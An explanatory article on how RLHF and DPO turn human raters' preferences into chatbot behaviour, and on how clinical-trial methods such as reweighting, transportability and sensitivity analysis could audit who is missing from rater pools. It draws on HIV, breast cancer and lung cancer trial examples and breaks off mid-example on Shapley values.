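# Who Is Missing from AI Alignment Data, and How Clinical-Trial Methods Could Audit It

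## Whose judgments train AI models, and how drug trials check who took part

Companies build AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in two broad stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous ones. Post-training teaches it to do both, partly by using human judgment. People compare different answers to the same request and mark the one they find better or safer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

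Researchers use the terms annotators, labelers and crowdworkers for the people who do the marking. All of them are raters, and the raters behind one dataset are its rater pool. A pool is rarely a representative sample of the public, or even of the people who will use the chatbot. How much this matters depends on whether the missing people would have chosen differently. Medical researchers face much the same question when a drug trial leaves out some of the patients who will later take the drug, and they have developed ways to find the gap and sometimes correct for it.

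### How raters' choices reach the developer

Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for customers tuning the models themselves, describes a record of preference data as a prompt (the user's request), a pair of responses, and an indication of which response a person preferred. The record contains no information about that person.

Raters often judge more than two answers at a time. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Other developers show two answers and ask how strongly the rater prefers one over the other. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook current to 2026,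 describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one answer. Training then used only which answer the rater preferred and discarded the strength of the preference.

Most of this work is commercial. A developer hires a data vendor, the two agree on long written instructions, and batches of judgments arrive weekly. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about half a million dollars over six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Developers also collect choices from ordinary users by showing two answers side by side or offering a thumbs-up button. Some tasks need no rater, such as mathematics, where a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

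Companies still use human raters for their newest models. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company engages crowd workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The paragraph on these workers covers their pay and working conditions but doesn't give their number or countries. Google (2026) lists human-preference data in its July summary of Gemini's training content. According to Lambert, people outside the companies don't know how much weight these judgments carry next to feedback from other AI models. Lambert also knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data along with their methods for collecting it.

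### How a reward model turns choices into scores

No developer can ask raters about every answer a chatbot will ever give, so it trains a second model to stand in for them. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score. The usual recipe goes back to a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

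$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, and A and B are two answers to it. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees the prompt prefers A to B. The answers' scores are r(x, A) and r(x, B). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability.

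To fit the scores, the developer takes a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts it on the recorded choices to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here, y_w (w for winner) is the answer the rater chose, y_l (l for loser) is the other answer, and 𝔼 is the average over all records. If the model scores the winner two points above the loser, the loss for that record is 0.13. If it scores the loser two points above the winner, the loss is 2.13. Training on many thousands of records adjusts the scores to best predict what raters chose. The formula is old but still used. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) names the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the strongest small public reward models. These are Bradley-Terry models trained on 26 million pairs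 that people and language models curated together.

The developer then has the chatbot answer new prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to shift the chatbot toward answers that score well. A penalty limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for answers that resemble the ones raters saw.

### How direct preference optimization skips the reward model

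Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the end of the process. For any set of scores, an exact expression gives the chatbot that best trades a high score against the penalty for moving away from its starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

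The starting model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π_ref(y | x), and the ideally trained model does so with probability π*(y | x). The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the trained model move far from the starting one. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

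Solving the same equation for the score gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, which is very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and both carry the same Z(x), so it cancels. The fitting rule becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u(x,y_w) - u(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

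where π_θ is the chatbot in training and u(x, y) = β log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is the score that its own probabilities imply. This is the reward model's loss with u in place of r. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the chatbot currently ranks the wrong way. In experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, small by present standards, direct preference optimization (DPO) did as well as the older procedure or better at summarizing and at single-turn dialogue.

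DPO changes little about the problem of missing raters. It uses the same preference pairs and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and any imbalance in the rater pool passes directly into the chatbot. Auditors no longer have a separate reward model to inspect, though anyone with both the tuned model and the starting model can still compute the implied scores.

### One score for everybody

The reward r(x, A) depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on the rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states the assumption behind this, which is that each prompt has one stable probability that A beats B, and disagreement among raters is noise around it. If that is right, more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. But if raters' judgments differ by age or country, more labels from the same pool only give a more precise estimate of that pool's preferences.

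The records often make it hard to tell which case applies. The same paper notes that rater identifiers are not reliably available. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one rater judge most of their comparisons, and a single judgment cannot show disagreement. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert lists what the one number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the rater's psychology and culture, and the interface they use. He leaves open whether disagreement between raters is noise or signal. Trial statisticians have a more developed vocabulary for that question.

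### What a drug trial establishes, and for whom

In a standard drug trial, researchers randomly assign participants to one of two treatments and compare their outcomes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for the treatment and chance differences, so a difference in outcomes reflects the drug. A trial that does this correctly has internal validity, meaning its estimate is correct for the kind of people who took part. It has external validity if the estimate is also correct for other people, usually the patients doctors will go on to treat.

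*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) describes how the people in a trial come to differ from the target population, the people to whom the result is meant to apply. Eligibility criteria and the practicalities of recruitment narrow that population to those the trial can enrol. Some participants then drop out, and if those with severe side effects leave, the data describe people who tolerate the drug. The review's running example is cancer research, where trials widely underrepresent African Americans although they are at increased risk for many cancers. A rater pool narrows in a similar way, from everyone to those registered with a vendor, then to those who pass a screening test, then to those whose work the buyer keeps.

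Degtiar and Rose distinguish generalizability from transportability. Generalizability concerns applying a result from a sample to the larger population it was drawn from, such as from a few hundred American raters to American adults. Transportability concerns applying it to a population at least partly outside the one studied, such as from those same Americans to users in India. Transporting a result requires more extrapolation, and formal attempts are rare even in medicine. *Use of transportability methods for real-world evidence generation*, a literature review, looked for studies that had transported an estimate of a treatment's effectiveness or safety to a real-world population. Of 458 records up to July 2023, six qualified, and two of those discussed all the assumptions they relied on.

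A study can differ from the real world in more than who takes part. Degtiar and Rose also list the setting, how the treatment is given and how the outcome is measured, and they note that most of the statistical methods adjust for differences in people and assume there are no others. These other differences matter for raters too. A paid worker who compares two answers to a stranger's question, while following written instructions and trying to meet a quota, is in a different position from someone who asked the question and will act on the answer. Making the pool of raters representative would not remove that difference.

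### Reading a rater pool as a trial

The two vocabularies line up as follows.

| In a drug trial | In preference data |
|---|---|
| Participant | Rater |
| Eligibility criteria | Hiring rules and screening tests |
| Two treatments | Two answers to the same prompt |
| Effect of one treatment compared with the other | Preference for one answer over the other |
| Effect modifier, such as age or severity of illness | Any trait along which preferences differ |
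| Patients who will receive the drug | The users, or the public |

Researchers have already begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats human ratings of AI output as a problem of external validity. It gives the example of English proficiency. If raters with weaker English drop out more often and also rate differently, the remaining ratings are biased.

In one row of the table, the analogy is loose. A trial participant usually receives one treatment, so researchers can't observe what the other would have done for that person and can only estimate an average effect across groups. A rater sees both answers, so each record shows an individual preference directly and the comparison needs no control group. Preference data faces other threats to internal validity. Lambert mentions raters who judge an answer by its opening words or favour longer answers.

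### A pool with too many young raters

Suppose that 80% of a rater pool is under 35, while in the target population the figure is 40%. For some prompt, 70% of younger people prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% of older people do. Age is an effect modifier. The pool's verdict is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62,

and the target population's verdict would be

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46.

The pool prefers A by 62% to 38%. The people for whom the developer is building the chatbot prefer B, if narrowly.

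The error of 16 percentage points has a simple structure. Write s for the share of young people in the pool and t for their share in the target, a for the young people's rate of preferring A and b for the older people's. The pool's average is sa + (1 − s)b, the target's is ta + (1 − t)b, and subtracting one from the other leaves

error = (s − t) × (a − b) = (0.8 − 0.4) × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

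The error equals the gap in composition times the gap in preference, so it is zero if either gap is zero. A pool badly skewed by age causes no error on a question where the age groups agree, as they presumably do on most requests to fix a spreadsheet formula. If 72% of one group and 68% of the other had preferred A, the same skew would have moved the result by 1.6 points and A would still have won. Degtiar and Rose give the general version for trials, where the choice of participants causes bias only if people differ in their chance of enrolling, the treatment's effect differs between people, and the two are correlated. Estimating the error therefore requires data on how the groups actually choose, as well as the pool's demographics.

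Training can make a modest error much larger. A reward model that reproduces the pool's split on this pair scores A about 0.49 points above B, or log(0.62/0.38), while one that reproduces the target population's split scores A 0.16 points below B. In the expression for the ideally trained chatbot, the score gap is divided by β. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives A and B equally often, this raises the odds to the tenth power. The chatbot then gives A about 99% of the time when trained on the pool, but about 17% of the time when trained on the target population. Real training does not reach this ideal, but it pushes in the same direction, so the model can end up giving the answer preferred by a majority of raters almost every time.

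Post-stratification corrects this by giving each group a weight equal to its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Younger raters get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and older raters get 0.6/0.2 = 3. In a pool of 100, 56 of the 80 younger raters chose A, and those 56 now count as 28. Six of the 20 older raters chose A, and those six count as 18. The weighted total for A is 46 out of 100, which is the correct share for the target population.

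This weighting makes the result less precise. Twenty people now account for three fifths of the result, and by the standard formula (the square of the summed weights over the sum of the squared weights) the 100 weighted raters give only as much precision as 50 equally weighted ones. The method also assumes that the older people in the pool choose as other older people would. If the pool had contained no one over 35, the weight would have been 0.6 divided by zero, and no reweighting could have recovered that group's opinion.

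### Where the comparison with trials breaks

A drug trial estimates a fact: the drug's average effect in the population the researchers have named. A better method gives a closer estimate. The 46% in the example is the same kind of fact. Trial statistics cannot help decide whether the chatbot ought to follow the 46%, because that is not a fact of this kind.

The choice of target population can change which answer is preferred. Suppose that 70% of the chatbot's users are under 35, compared with 40% of the public, and that 58% of users prefer A, compared with 46% of the public. Both estimates are correct, but A has majority support only among users. Ouyang and colleagues name several parties with a claim to be heard, including the company that trains the model, the customers who build products on it, the end users, and the wider population it affects. They state that they do not claim their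 own raters were the right source. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that helps physicians take clinical notes. The physicians are the users, but the patients have at least as much at stake.

Giving each person equal weight is also a moral position. If the disputed prompt concerned life in a care home, there would be a decent argument for giving older people more than their 60% of the weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when text disproportionately affects a minority, raters from that minority might deserve extra weight. Post-stratification can be done with any weights and does not determine which are fair. There is no neutral voting rule to use instead. Lambert cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one satisfies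 even a few basic conditions of fairness.

Counting preferences is the wrong procedure for some questions. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half of all people hold a misconception, nobody wants a model that repeats it in half of its answers. For a question about drug interactions, a pool restricted to pharmacists may serve the public better than a perfect sample of the public. An exclusion can therefore be justified in preference data, as it can in a trial that turns away patients whom the drug would endanger. But someone has to justify it, and at present raters seldom do. Ziems and colleagues point out that raters supply the judgments, while project managers and paying clients often decide which values those judgments should reflect.

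## An HIV trial reweighted to match the people who had the infection

The age correction in the young-rater example involved one characteristic and two groups, but real samples usually differ from their target populations in several ways. *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (Cole and Stuart, 2010) extends the correction to such samples and applies it to ACTG 320, a trial that helped to establish three-drug treatment for HIV.

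### Who took part, and who had the infection

The AIDS Clinical Trials Group, an American research network, enrolled 1,156 adults with HIV in 1996 and 1997. All had advanced disease, with no more than 200 CD4 cells (the immune cells that the virus destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood. The researchers randomly assigned 579 of them to a two-drug regimen and the other 577 to the same regimen plus a third drug, indinavir. About 11% of the two-drug group developed AIDS or died during the trial, compared with 6% of the three-drug group.

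Researchers usually summarize such a result as a hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups among patients who have not yet had one. In Cole and Stuart's analysis it was 0.51, so patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died at about half the rate of patients on two. The 95% confidence interval was 0.33 to 0.77, well below the value of 1 that would mean no difference.

Their target population was the people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006, whom the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated at more than 50,000. These people were younger than the trial's patients, and a larger share of them were women or Black. After weighting for age, sex and race, the hazard ratio was 0.57, with an interval from 0.33 to 1.00. Cole and Stuart describe the benefit as muted by 12%, since 0.57 is about 12% higher than the unweighted 0.51. The estimate changed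 only a little, but the interval widened until its upper end reached 1.00, which means no effect.

Three-drug treatment was already standard by 2006, so this number was useful for demonstrating the method, and doctors didn't need it to choose between the two regimens. Cole and Stuart also tested the method on simulated trials, where they knew the true answer. When the treatment worked better for some patients than for others, the ordinary analysis was biased and its confidence intervals missed the true answer too often. The weighted analysis was largely unbiased, and its intervals contained the true answer about as often as they should.

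### Building the weights

The method starts with a model of participation. The analyst puts the participants and a description of the target population into one file, and marks each person S = 1 for the sample or S = 0 for the target. A logistic regression then estimates how the odds of being in the sample depend on the characteristics z₁, z₂ and so on that the file records for both groups:

$$\log \frac{P(S=1 \mid z)}{P(S=0 \mid z)} = b_0 + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + \dots$$

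Each participant's weight is the inverse of those odds:

$$w(z) = \frac{P(S=0 \mid z)}{P(S=1 \mid z)}$$

People of a kind that is scarce in the sample but common in the target get large weights.

With a single characteristic, this reduces to post-stratification. In the pool of 100 raters, 80 are under 35. If we add 1,000 people to represent the target population, 400 of them under 35, the inverse odds are 400/80 = 5 for younger people and 600/20 = 30 for older people. Only the ratio between weights matters, and 5 to 30 is the same as 0.5 to 3.

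The regression is useful when there are many characteristics. Six age bands, two sexes and four racial groups make 48 combinations, and a sample of ordinary size may have nobody in some of them. The regression still produces a weight for every participant because it assumes the characteristics combine in a simple way, for example that being older changes the odds of taking part by the same factor for men and women. If this assumption is wrong, the weights will be wrong.

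The last step is to repeat the original analysis with the weights. For an HIV trial, that means a weighted estimate of the hazard ratio. For a pair of chatbot answers, it means the weighted share of raters who chose answer A, Σwy/Σw, where w is a rater's weight and y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 otherwise.

Cole and Stuart's own weights used the inverse probability of participation, multiplied by the overall participation rate, instead of the inverse odds (Buchanan 2014, *Causal Inference in HIV/AIDS Research*). That version suits a sample drawn from inside the target population. The inverse-odds version, which Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2017) derived, suits a sample and a target made up of different people. Strictly, ACTG 320 calls for the inverse-odds version, since nobody who joined an HIV trial in 1996 could have caught the virus in 2006. Before any rescaling, the two weights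 differ by one, because 1/p − (1 − p)/p = 1. If participants make up 2% of the file, the weights are 50 and 49, and the choice hardly matters. It matters in the small rater file, where older raters should count six times as much as younger ones but inverse probabilities give them only 31/6, or about 5.2, times the weight.

### Predicting the missing answers instead

Another approach models the outcome instead of participation. The analyst uses the sample to fit a model that predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics z, applies it to everyone in the target population, and averages the predictions. In a trial, the analyst does this for each treatment and takes the difference between the two averages. For raters, one prediction per person is enough. A model fitted to the pool would predict that 70% of younger people and 30% of older people choose A, and averaging over a target population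 that is 40% young gives 46%, the same answer as weighting.

In *Transporting*, Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on the same data. Their trial compared two chemotherapy regimens after breast cancer surgery and enrolled women between 2002 and 2010. The target population was 46,739 women in a national cancer registry who were diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. About 26% of the trial's patients were 60 or older, compared with 60% of the women in the registry.

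| Method | Extra deaths within six years on paclitaxel (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trial as it was | 1.3 | −0.5 to 3.2 |
| Weighted to the registry | 2.4 | −0.3 to 5.5 |
| Outcome model applied to the registry | 2.6 | −0.1 to 5.4 |

Here the adjustment increased the difference between the treatments, whereas in the HIV trial it reduced the difference. All three intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't settle which regimen is better for either population. But the two methods agree closely, which is some reassurance that neither model is badly wrong.

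Webster-Clark and colleagues' first regression failed to bring the age groups into line, so they let the effect of age on participation vary between different kinds of patient. That fixed age, but the weighting overcorrected the share of women with no cancer in their lymph nodes. This share was 90.5% in the trial and 82.6% in the registry, and weighting lowered the trial's figure to 77.8%. The trial also had no result for HER2, a protein that affects treatment, in 53% of patients, so they had to merge "unknown" with "negative" in both sources. Anyone weighting raters to a census will face the same difficulty, since the vendor and the census bureau must have asked about education or ethnicity in compatible ways.

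Outcome models are usually somewhat more precise than weights in simple settings. They can also extrapolate, which is useful but risky. A model fitted to raters aged 18 to 50 will produce a prediction for an 80-year-old, even though it has no data on anyone near that age. This problem is easier to notice with weighting, because a few weights become very large when a group in the target population is almost absent from the sample.

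### Combining the two

An analyst who doesn't know which model to trust can use both. The combined estimate starts from the outcome model's average prediction for the target population, then corrects it by the model's average error in the weighted sample:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{\text{target}} m(z_j) \;+\; \frac{\sum_{\text{sample}} w_i\,\big(y_i - m(z_i)\big)}{\sum_{\text{sample}} w_i}$$

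Here m(z) is the predicted outcome for a person with characteristics z, and N_T is the number of people in the target file. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the outcome model or the participation model is correct.

The rater example shows why. Suppose the outcome model ignores age and predicts 62% for everybody, which is 16 points too high for the target population. This prediction is 8 points too low for younger raters, who chose A 70% of the time, and 32 points too high for older raters, who chose it 30% of the time. With correct weights, the average correction is 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 32 = −16 points, which brings the estimate to 46%. Now suppose the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong because they count every rater equally. The model's errors average zero within each age group, so the correction is zero under any weights, and the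 estimate is again 46%. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 62%, the same as with no adjustment.

This protects only against a badly specified model. If the data omit a characteristic that matters, both models lack it and the combined estimate is biased too.

### What has to be true

All three methods assume that the measured characteristics capture every effect modifier that differs between the sample and the target. For a trial of treatment 1 against treatment 0, with Y¹ and Y⁰ as a person's outcomes under each, the condition is

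$$E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid z, S=1] = E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid z, S=0].$$

This assumes that among people with the same z, the average effect is the same inside and outside the sample. For raters, the equivalent assumption is P(A ≻ B | z, S = 1) = P(A ≻ B | z, S = 0). The corrected figure of 46% relied on this with age as the only variable in z, which is a lot to assume about people who have signed up for paid rating work online.

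Whether a characteristic is an effect modifier depends on how the analyst measures the effect. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 20% to 10% in very sick patients and from 2% to 1% in healthier ones. It halves the risk in both groups, so severity of illness isn't an effect modifier on the ratio scale. It is a strong one on the difference scale, because the drug saves ten lives per hundred very sick patients and only one per hundred healthier patients. Webster-Clark and colleagues recommend choosing a scale first, because adjusting for characteristics that don't modify the effect on that scale can reduce precision without any benefit.

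The other main assumption is overlap: every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the sample. In symbols,

$$P(S=1 \mid z) > 0 \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } P(z \mid S=0) > 0.$$

The requirement runs in one direction. A sample may contain kinds of people whom the target lacks, and they simply receive a weight of zero. Entry rules are the most obvious threat to overlap. Buchanan cites a review that applied the entry rules of 20 trials from the network behind ACTG 320 to a large cohort of American women with HIV. Depending on the trial, the rules would have shut out between 28% and 68% of the cohort. (Whether such rules are necessary is the subject of the lung cancer case.)

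Webster-Clark and colleagues add that taking part in the trial must not change the outcome, and that the treatment must be the same inside and outside the trial. For preference data, these conditions are another reason to consider the difference between a paid rater working from written instructions and a user with a question of their own.

Cole and Stuart write that their 12% holds only under the first assumption, that they have measured and correctly modelled whatever affects both participation and the size of the benefit. They had data on age, sex and race. The trial admitted only patients with CD4 counts of 200 or less, while most people who have recently caught HIV have counts well above that. The benefit was similar in patients with counts above and below 50, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show what it would be at 500. If the benefit is different at that level, overlap fails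 on a characteristic that matters, and no weighting of the trial's patients can fix that.

### Testing for a characteristic nobody measured

An analyst cannot confirm the first assumption from the sample alone, because the sample contains no outcomes for people outside it. But the analyst can use sensitivity analysis to examine how wrong the assumption would have to be before the conclusion changed.

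*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) addresses the common problem of having data on a characteristic for the trial but not for the target population. In the simplest case, the effect changes by a fixed amount with the characteristic, and the error is the difference in composition multiplied by the difference in effect, as in the age example. The analyst gets the difference in effect from the trial and tries a range of plausible values for the target population's composition.

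Suppose the developer also asked its raters whether they attend religious services weekly. After weighting for age, 30% of the pool attends weekly, and these raters are 20 points less likely to choose A than others of the same age. The share in the target population is unknown, but if it is 50%, the estimate for A falls by 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 points, from 46% to 42%. For A to tie with B, the share would have to be as low as 10%. An auditor who finds 10% implausible can still conclude that B is ahead, at least as far as religion is concerned.

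If the developer never asked the question, both gaps are guesses, but we can still calculate how large they would have to be. Their product has to reach 0.04 to overturn the result, which could mean two gaps of 20 points, or one of 10 and one of 40. People can then argue about whether any real characteristic is that unbalanced and that divisive. It's not hard to think of candidates, because the margin is only four points.

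### What weighting costs in precision

If the raters' individual answers all have the same variance, σ², the variance of their weighted average is σ²Σw²/(Σw)². The average of n equally weighted answers has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

The figure of 50 for the reweighted rater pool came from this calculation. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 9 = 200, which gives 100²/200 = 50.

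With an effective sample size of 50, the margin of error around the 46% is about 14 points, compared with 10 for a hundred equally weighted raters. Reweighting has removed the bias from age, but the interval runs from 32% to 60%, so the auditor still can't rule out that most people prefer A. The auditor can narrow the interval by recruiting more older raters. Forty more would raise the effective sample size to 125, whereas forty more younger raters would raise it only to 52.

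The same reasoning explains the wider interval in the HIV trial. On the logarithmic scale used to calculate intervals for hazard ratios, Cole and Stuart's weighted interval is about 1.3 times as wide as the original. Width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so weighting reduced precision about as much as discarding 40% of the patients would have. A developer that reweights raters before training loses precision in a similar way.

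### Whether to want a representative sample at all

In their 2013 article *Why Representativeness Should Be Avoided*, the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman, John Gallacher and Elizabeth Hatch disputed the assumption behind all this effort, that an unrepresentative sample is a defect. In a passage that Buchanan quotes, they wrote that "it is not representativeness of the study subjects that enhances generalization". They argued that generalization depends instead on knowing the conditions under which an effect occurs and understanding its mechanism. For example, some of the most important early evidence linking smoking to lung cancer came from a study of British doctors, a very unusual group, and nobody supposed that tobacco harmed only doctors.

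Shah Ebrahim and George Davey Smith replied in the same journal, asking in their title whether researchers should always deliberately be non-representative. They thought the value of a representative sample depends on the study. Buchanan accepts part of Rothman's case, because a skewed sample does no harm if the effect is the same for everyone. But she points out that a representative sample is the easiest way to get a result that applies to the target population, and that an analyst who doesn't know what modifies the effect has little basis for applying the result outside the sample.

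Evidence from very large volunteer studies has since made the skewed sample harder to defend. UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 people, invited nine million, of whom 5.5% joined. The volunteers were healthier and better educated than the British public. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) reports that when researchers reweighted them to resemble the people invited, nearly all the associations examined between demographic characteristics proved to have been biased, and some changed sign. In another of the paper's examples, a large sample also failed to prevent bias. In early 2021, a survey of American Facebook users collected 250,000 responses a week and overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points, while an online panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official figure.

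Chiolero nonetheless agrees with Rothman that a representative sample is neither necessary nor sufficient. A perfect random sample of one country may be a poor guide to another, and an unrepresentative sample can be useful if the researchers have measured the right characteristics. He recommends that researchers name the population they want to inform, measure whatever modifies the result, and report the degree to which the result carries over. Where random sampling is impossible, he suggests deliberately recruiting people who are expected to differ from one another.

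Both sides of this dispute apply to preference data. When a question has a correct answer, like the one about drug interactions, the raters should be a narrow pool of experts. When the question is which of two replies to a grieving person is kinder, the developer wants to know what share of people would choose each reply. Even those who think representativeness is overrated in the search for causes generally accept that it matters for a descriptive figure like this. Chiolero's advice seems more practical for raters, because few developers could draw a random sample of their users' countries, but any of them could record their raters' characteristics. Recording these is also the minimum that the methods require. Lund and Matthews (2024), in *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs*, likewise tell people who run trials that extending a result requires data on individuals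 in both the trial and the target population, so somebody has to collect it at the start.

### How often researchers use these methods

*When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* (Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies up to December 2024 that transported an estimated effect from one population to another. The search found 64, nearly half of them from the last two years it covered. Statisticians are producing methods much faster than other researchers are adopting them. Of the 64 studies, 44 were mainly about developing new methods, and only 20 applied an existing method to a practical question. Only one of those 20 appeared in 2024.

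Of the 20 applied studies, 16 started from a multicentre randomized trial. Half of the 20 used the methods as Cole and Stuart did, to estimate an effect in a population for which the researchers lacked complete data on treatments and outcomes. One of these extended the results of two heart failure trials to patients in a Scottish registry, with only a moderate loss of precision.

In nine studies, the researchers already had data on treatments and outcomes in the target population, so they could compare the adjusted estimate with the actual results. One group adjusted survival figures for American cancer patients to match the characteristics of Canadian patients, then compared them with the Canadians' actual survival. Others examined how much of the difference between two places the measured characteristics could explain. Comparing an adjusted estimate with actual results is the most direct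 test of whether the adjustment works, and a developer could run the same test on a rater pool. The developer would recruit a modest sample of the people missing from the pool, show them the same pairs of answers, and check whether the weighted pool's choices had predicted theirs.

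## Lung cancer trials: testing which entry rules exclude patients without need

Reweighting cannot help people whom a trial's entry rules exclude entirely. Trials have these rules to protect patients whom a drug may endanger and to keep the group uniform, which makes a real effect easier to tell from chance. In 2021 Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues published Trial Pathfinder, a method for identifying which rules a trial could drop, and tried it on lung cancer trials.

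### How many patients the rules exclude

*A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) covers 52 studies that compared participants in heart disease, mental health and cancer trials with ordinary patients. In 37 of them (71%), the researchers concluded that the trial samples did not represent the patients doctors see, or that the differences might limit how widely the results applied.

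Many of these studies applied trials' entry rules to the records of ordinary patients, which produced 54 exclusion rates. In 36 of the 54 cases, the rules would have excluded more than half of the patients. This was most common in mental health trials (16 of 18), followed by cancer (12 of 18) and heart disease (8 of 18). Excessive caution doesn't explain all of these exclusions, because nearly 75% of patients with depression still failed to qualify when one study kept only the rules that the researchers considered strictly necessary for safety.

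*Rationale, Strengths, and Limitations of Real-World Evidence in Oncology* (Azoulay, 2022) describes a study of about 125,000 people in a cancer registry in Alberta, Canada, who had one of 11 common cancers between 2004 and 2015. Entry rules that most cancer trials share would have excluded 38% of them. Age was the most common reason, with 30,661 people over 75, equal to nearly two thirds of the number excluded. About 11,000 had heart disease, and smaller groups had kidney disease, uncontrolled diabetes or liver disease.

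In American records, strict rules were also more likely to exclude older, Black, Latino and poorer patients, according to *Broadening Eligibility Criteria and Diversity among Patients for Cancer Clinical Trials* (Kaur, Frahm and colleagues, 2024). Looser rules made 78% more patients eligible, but patients who qualified only under the looser rules died at 1.31 times the rate of those who met the strict ones.

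That finding is about prognosis and does not by itself justify strict rules. Sicker patients can die sooner on either treatment and still gain as much from the better one as healthier patients do. To learn whether a rule is necessary, researchers have to compare the two treatments among the people it excludes.

### Running an old trial again with different rules

Doctors often prescribe a cancer drug to patients who would not have qualified for its trial, so medical records contain outcomes that the trial lacks. Liu and colleagues used the records of 61,094 Americans with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type. The records came from Flatiron Health, a company that compiles data from about 280 cancer clinics. For each of ten completed trials, the researchers followed the same procedure:

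1. Find the patients who received either of the trial's two treatments at the same stage of their care.
2. Keep those who meet the trial's entry rules, as far as the records show.
3. Weight the two treatment groups so that they resemble each other, then estimate the hazard ratio for death.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other combinations of the rules.

The third step is needed because doctors chose which treatment each patient received, rather than assigning treatments at random. These weights make the two treatment groups comparable with each other, whereas the weights in the HIV study made a trial's participants resemble an outside population.

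### Giving each rule a score

The effect of one rule depends on which other rules apply. If two rules exclude the same patients, dropping only one of them admits no new patients. An analyst who tested the rules one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, even if those patients respond to the drug very differently from everyone else.

Trial Pathfinder avoids this mistake by using the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. Here, a rule's Shapley value is the change in the hazard ratio when the analyst adds that rule, averaged over every order in which the rules could be added.

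Take an invented trial with two rules. One requires patients to be physically fit, and the other sets a threshold for a blood test.

| Rules applied | Eligible patients | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Fitness only | 700 | 0.72 |
| Blood test only | 600 | 0.82 |
| Both | 450 | 0.75 |

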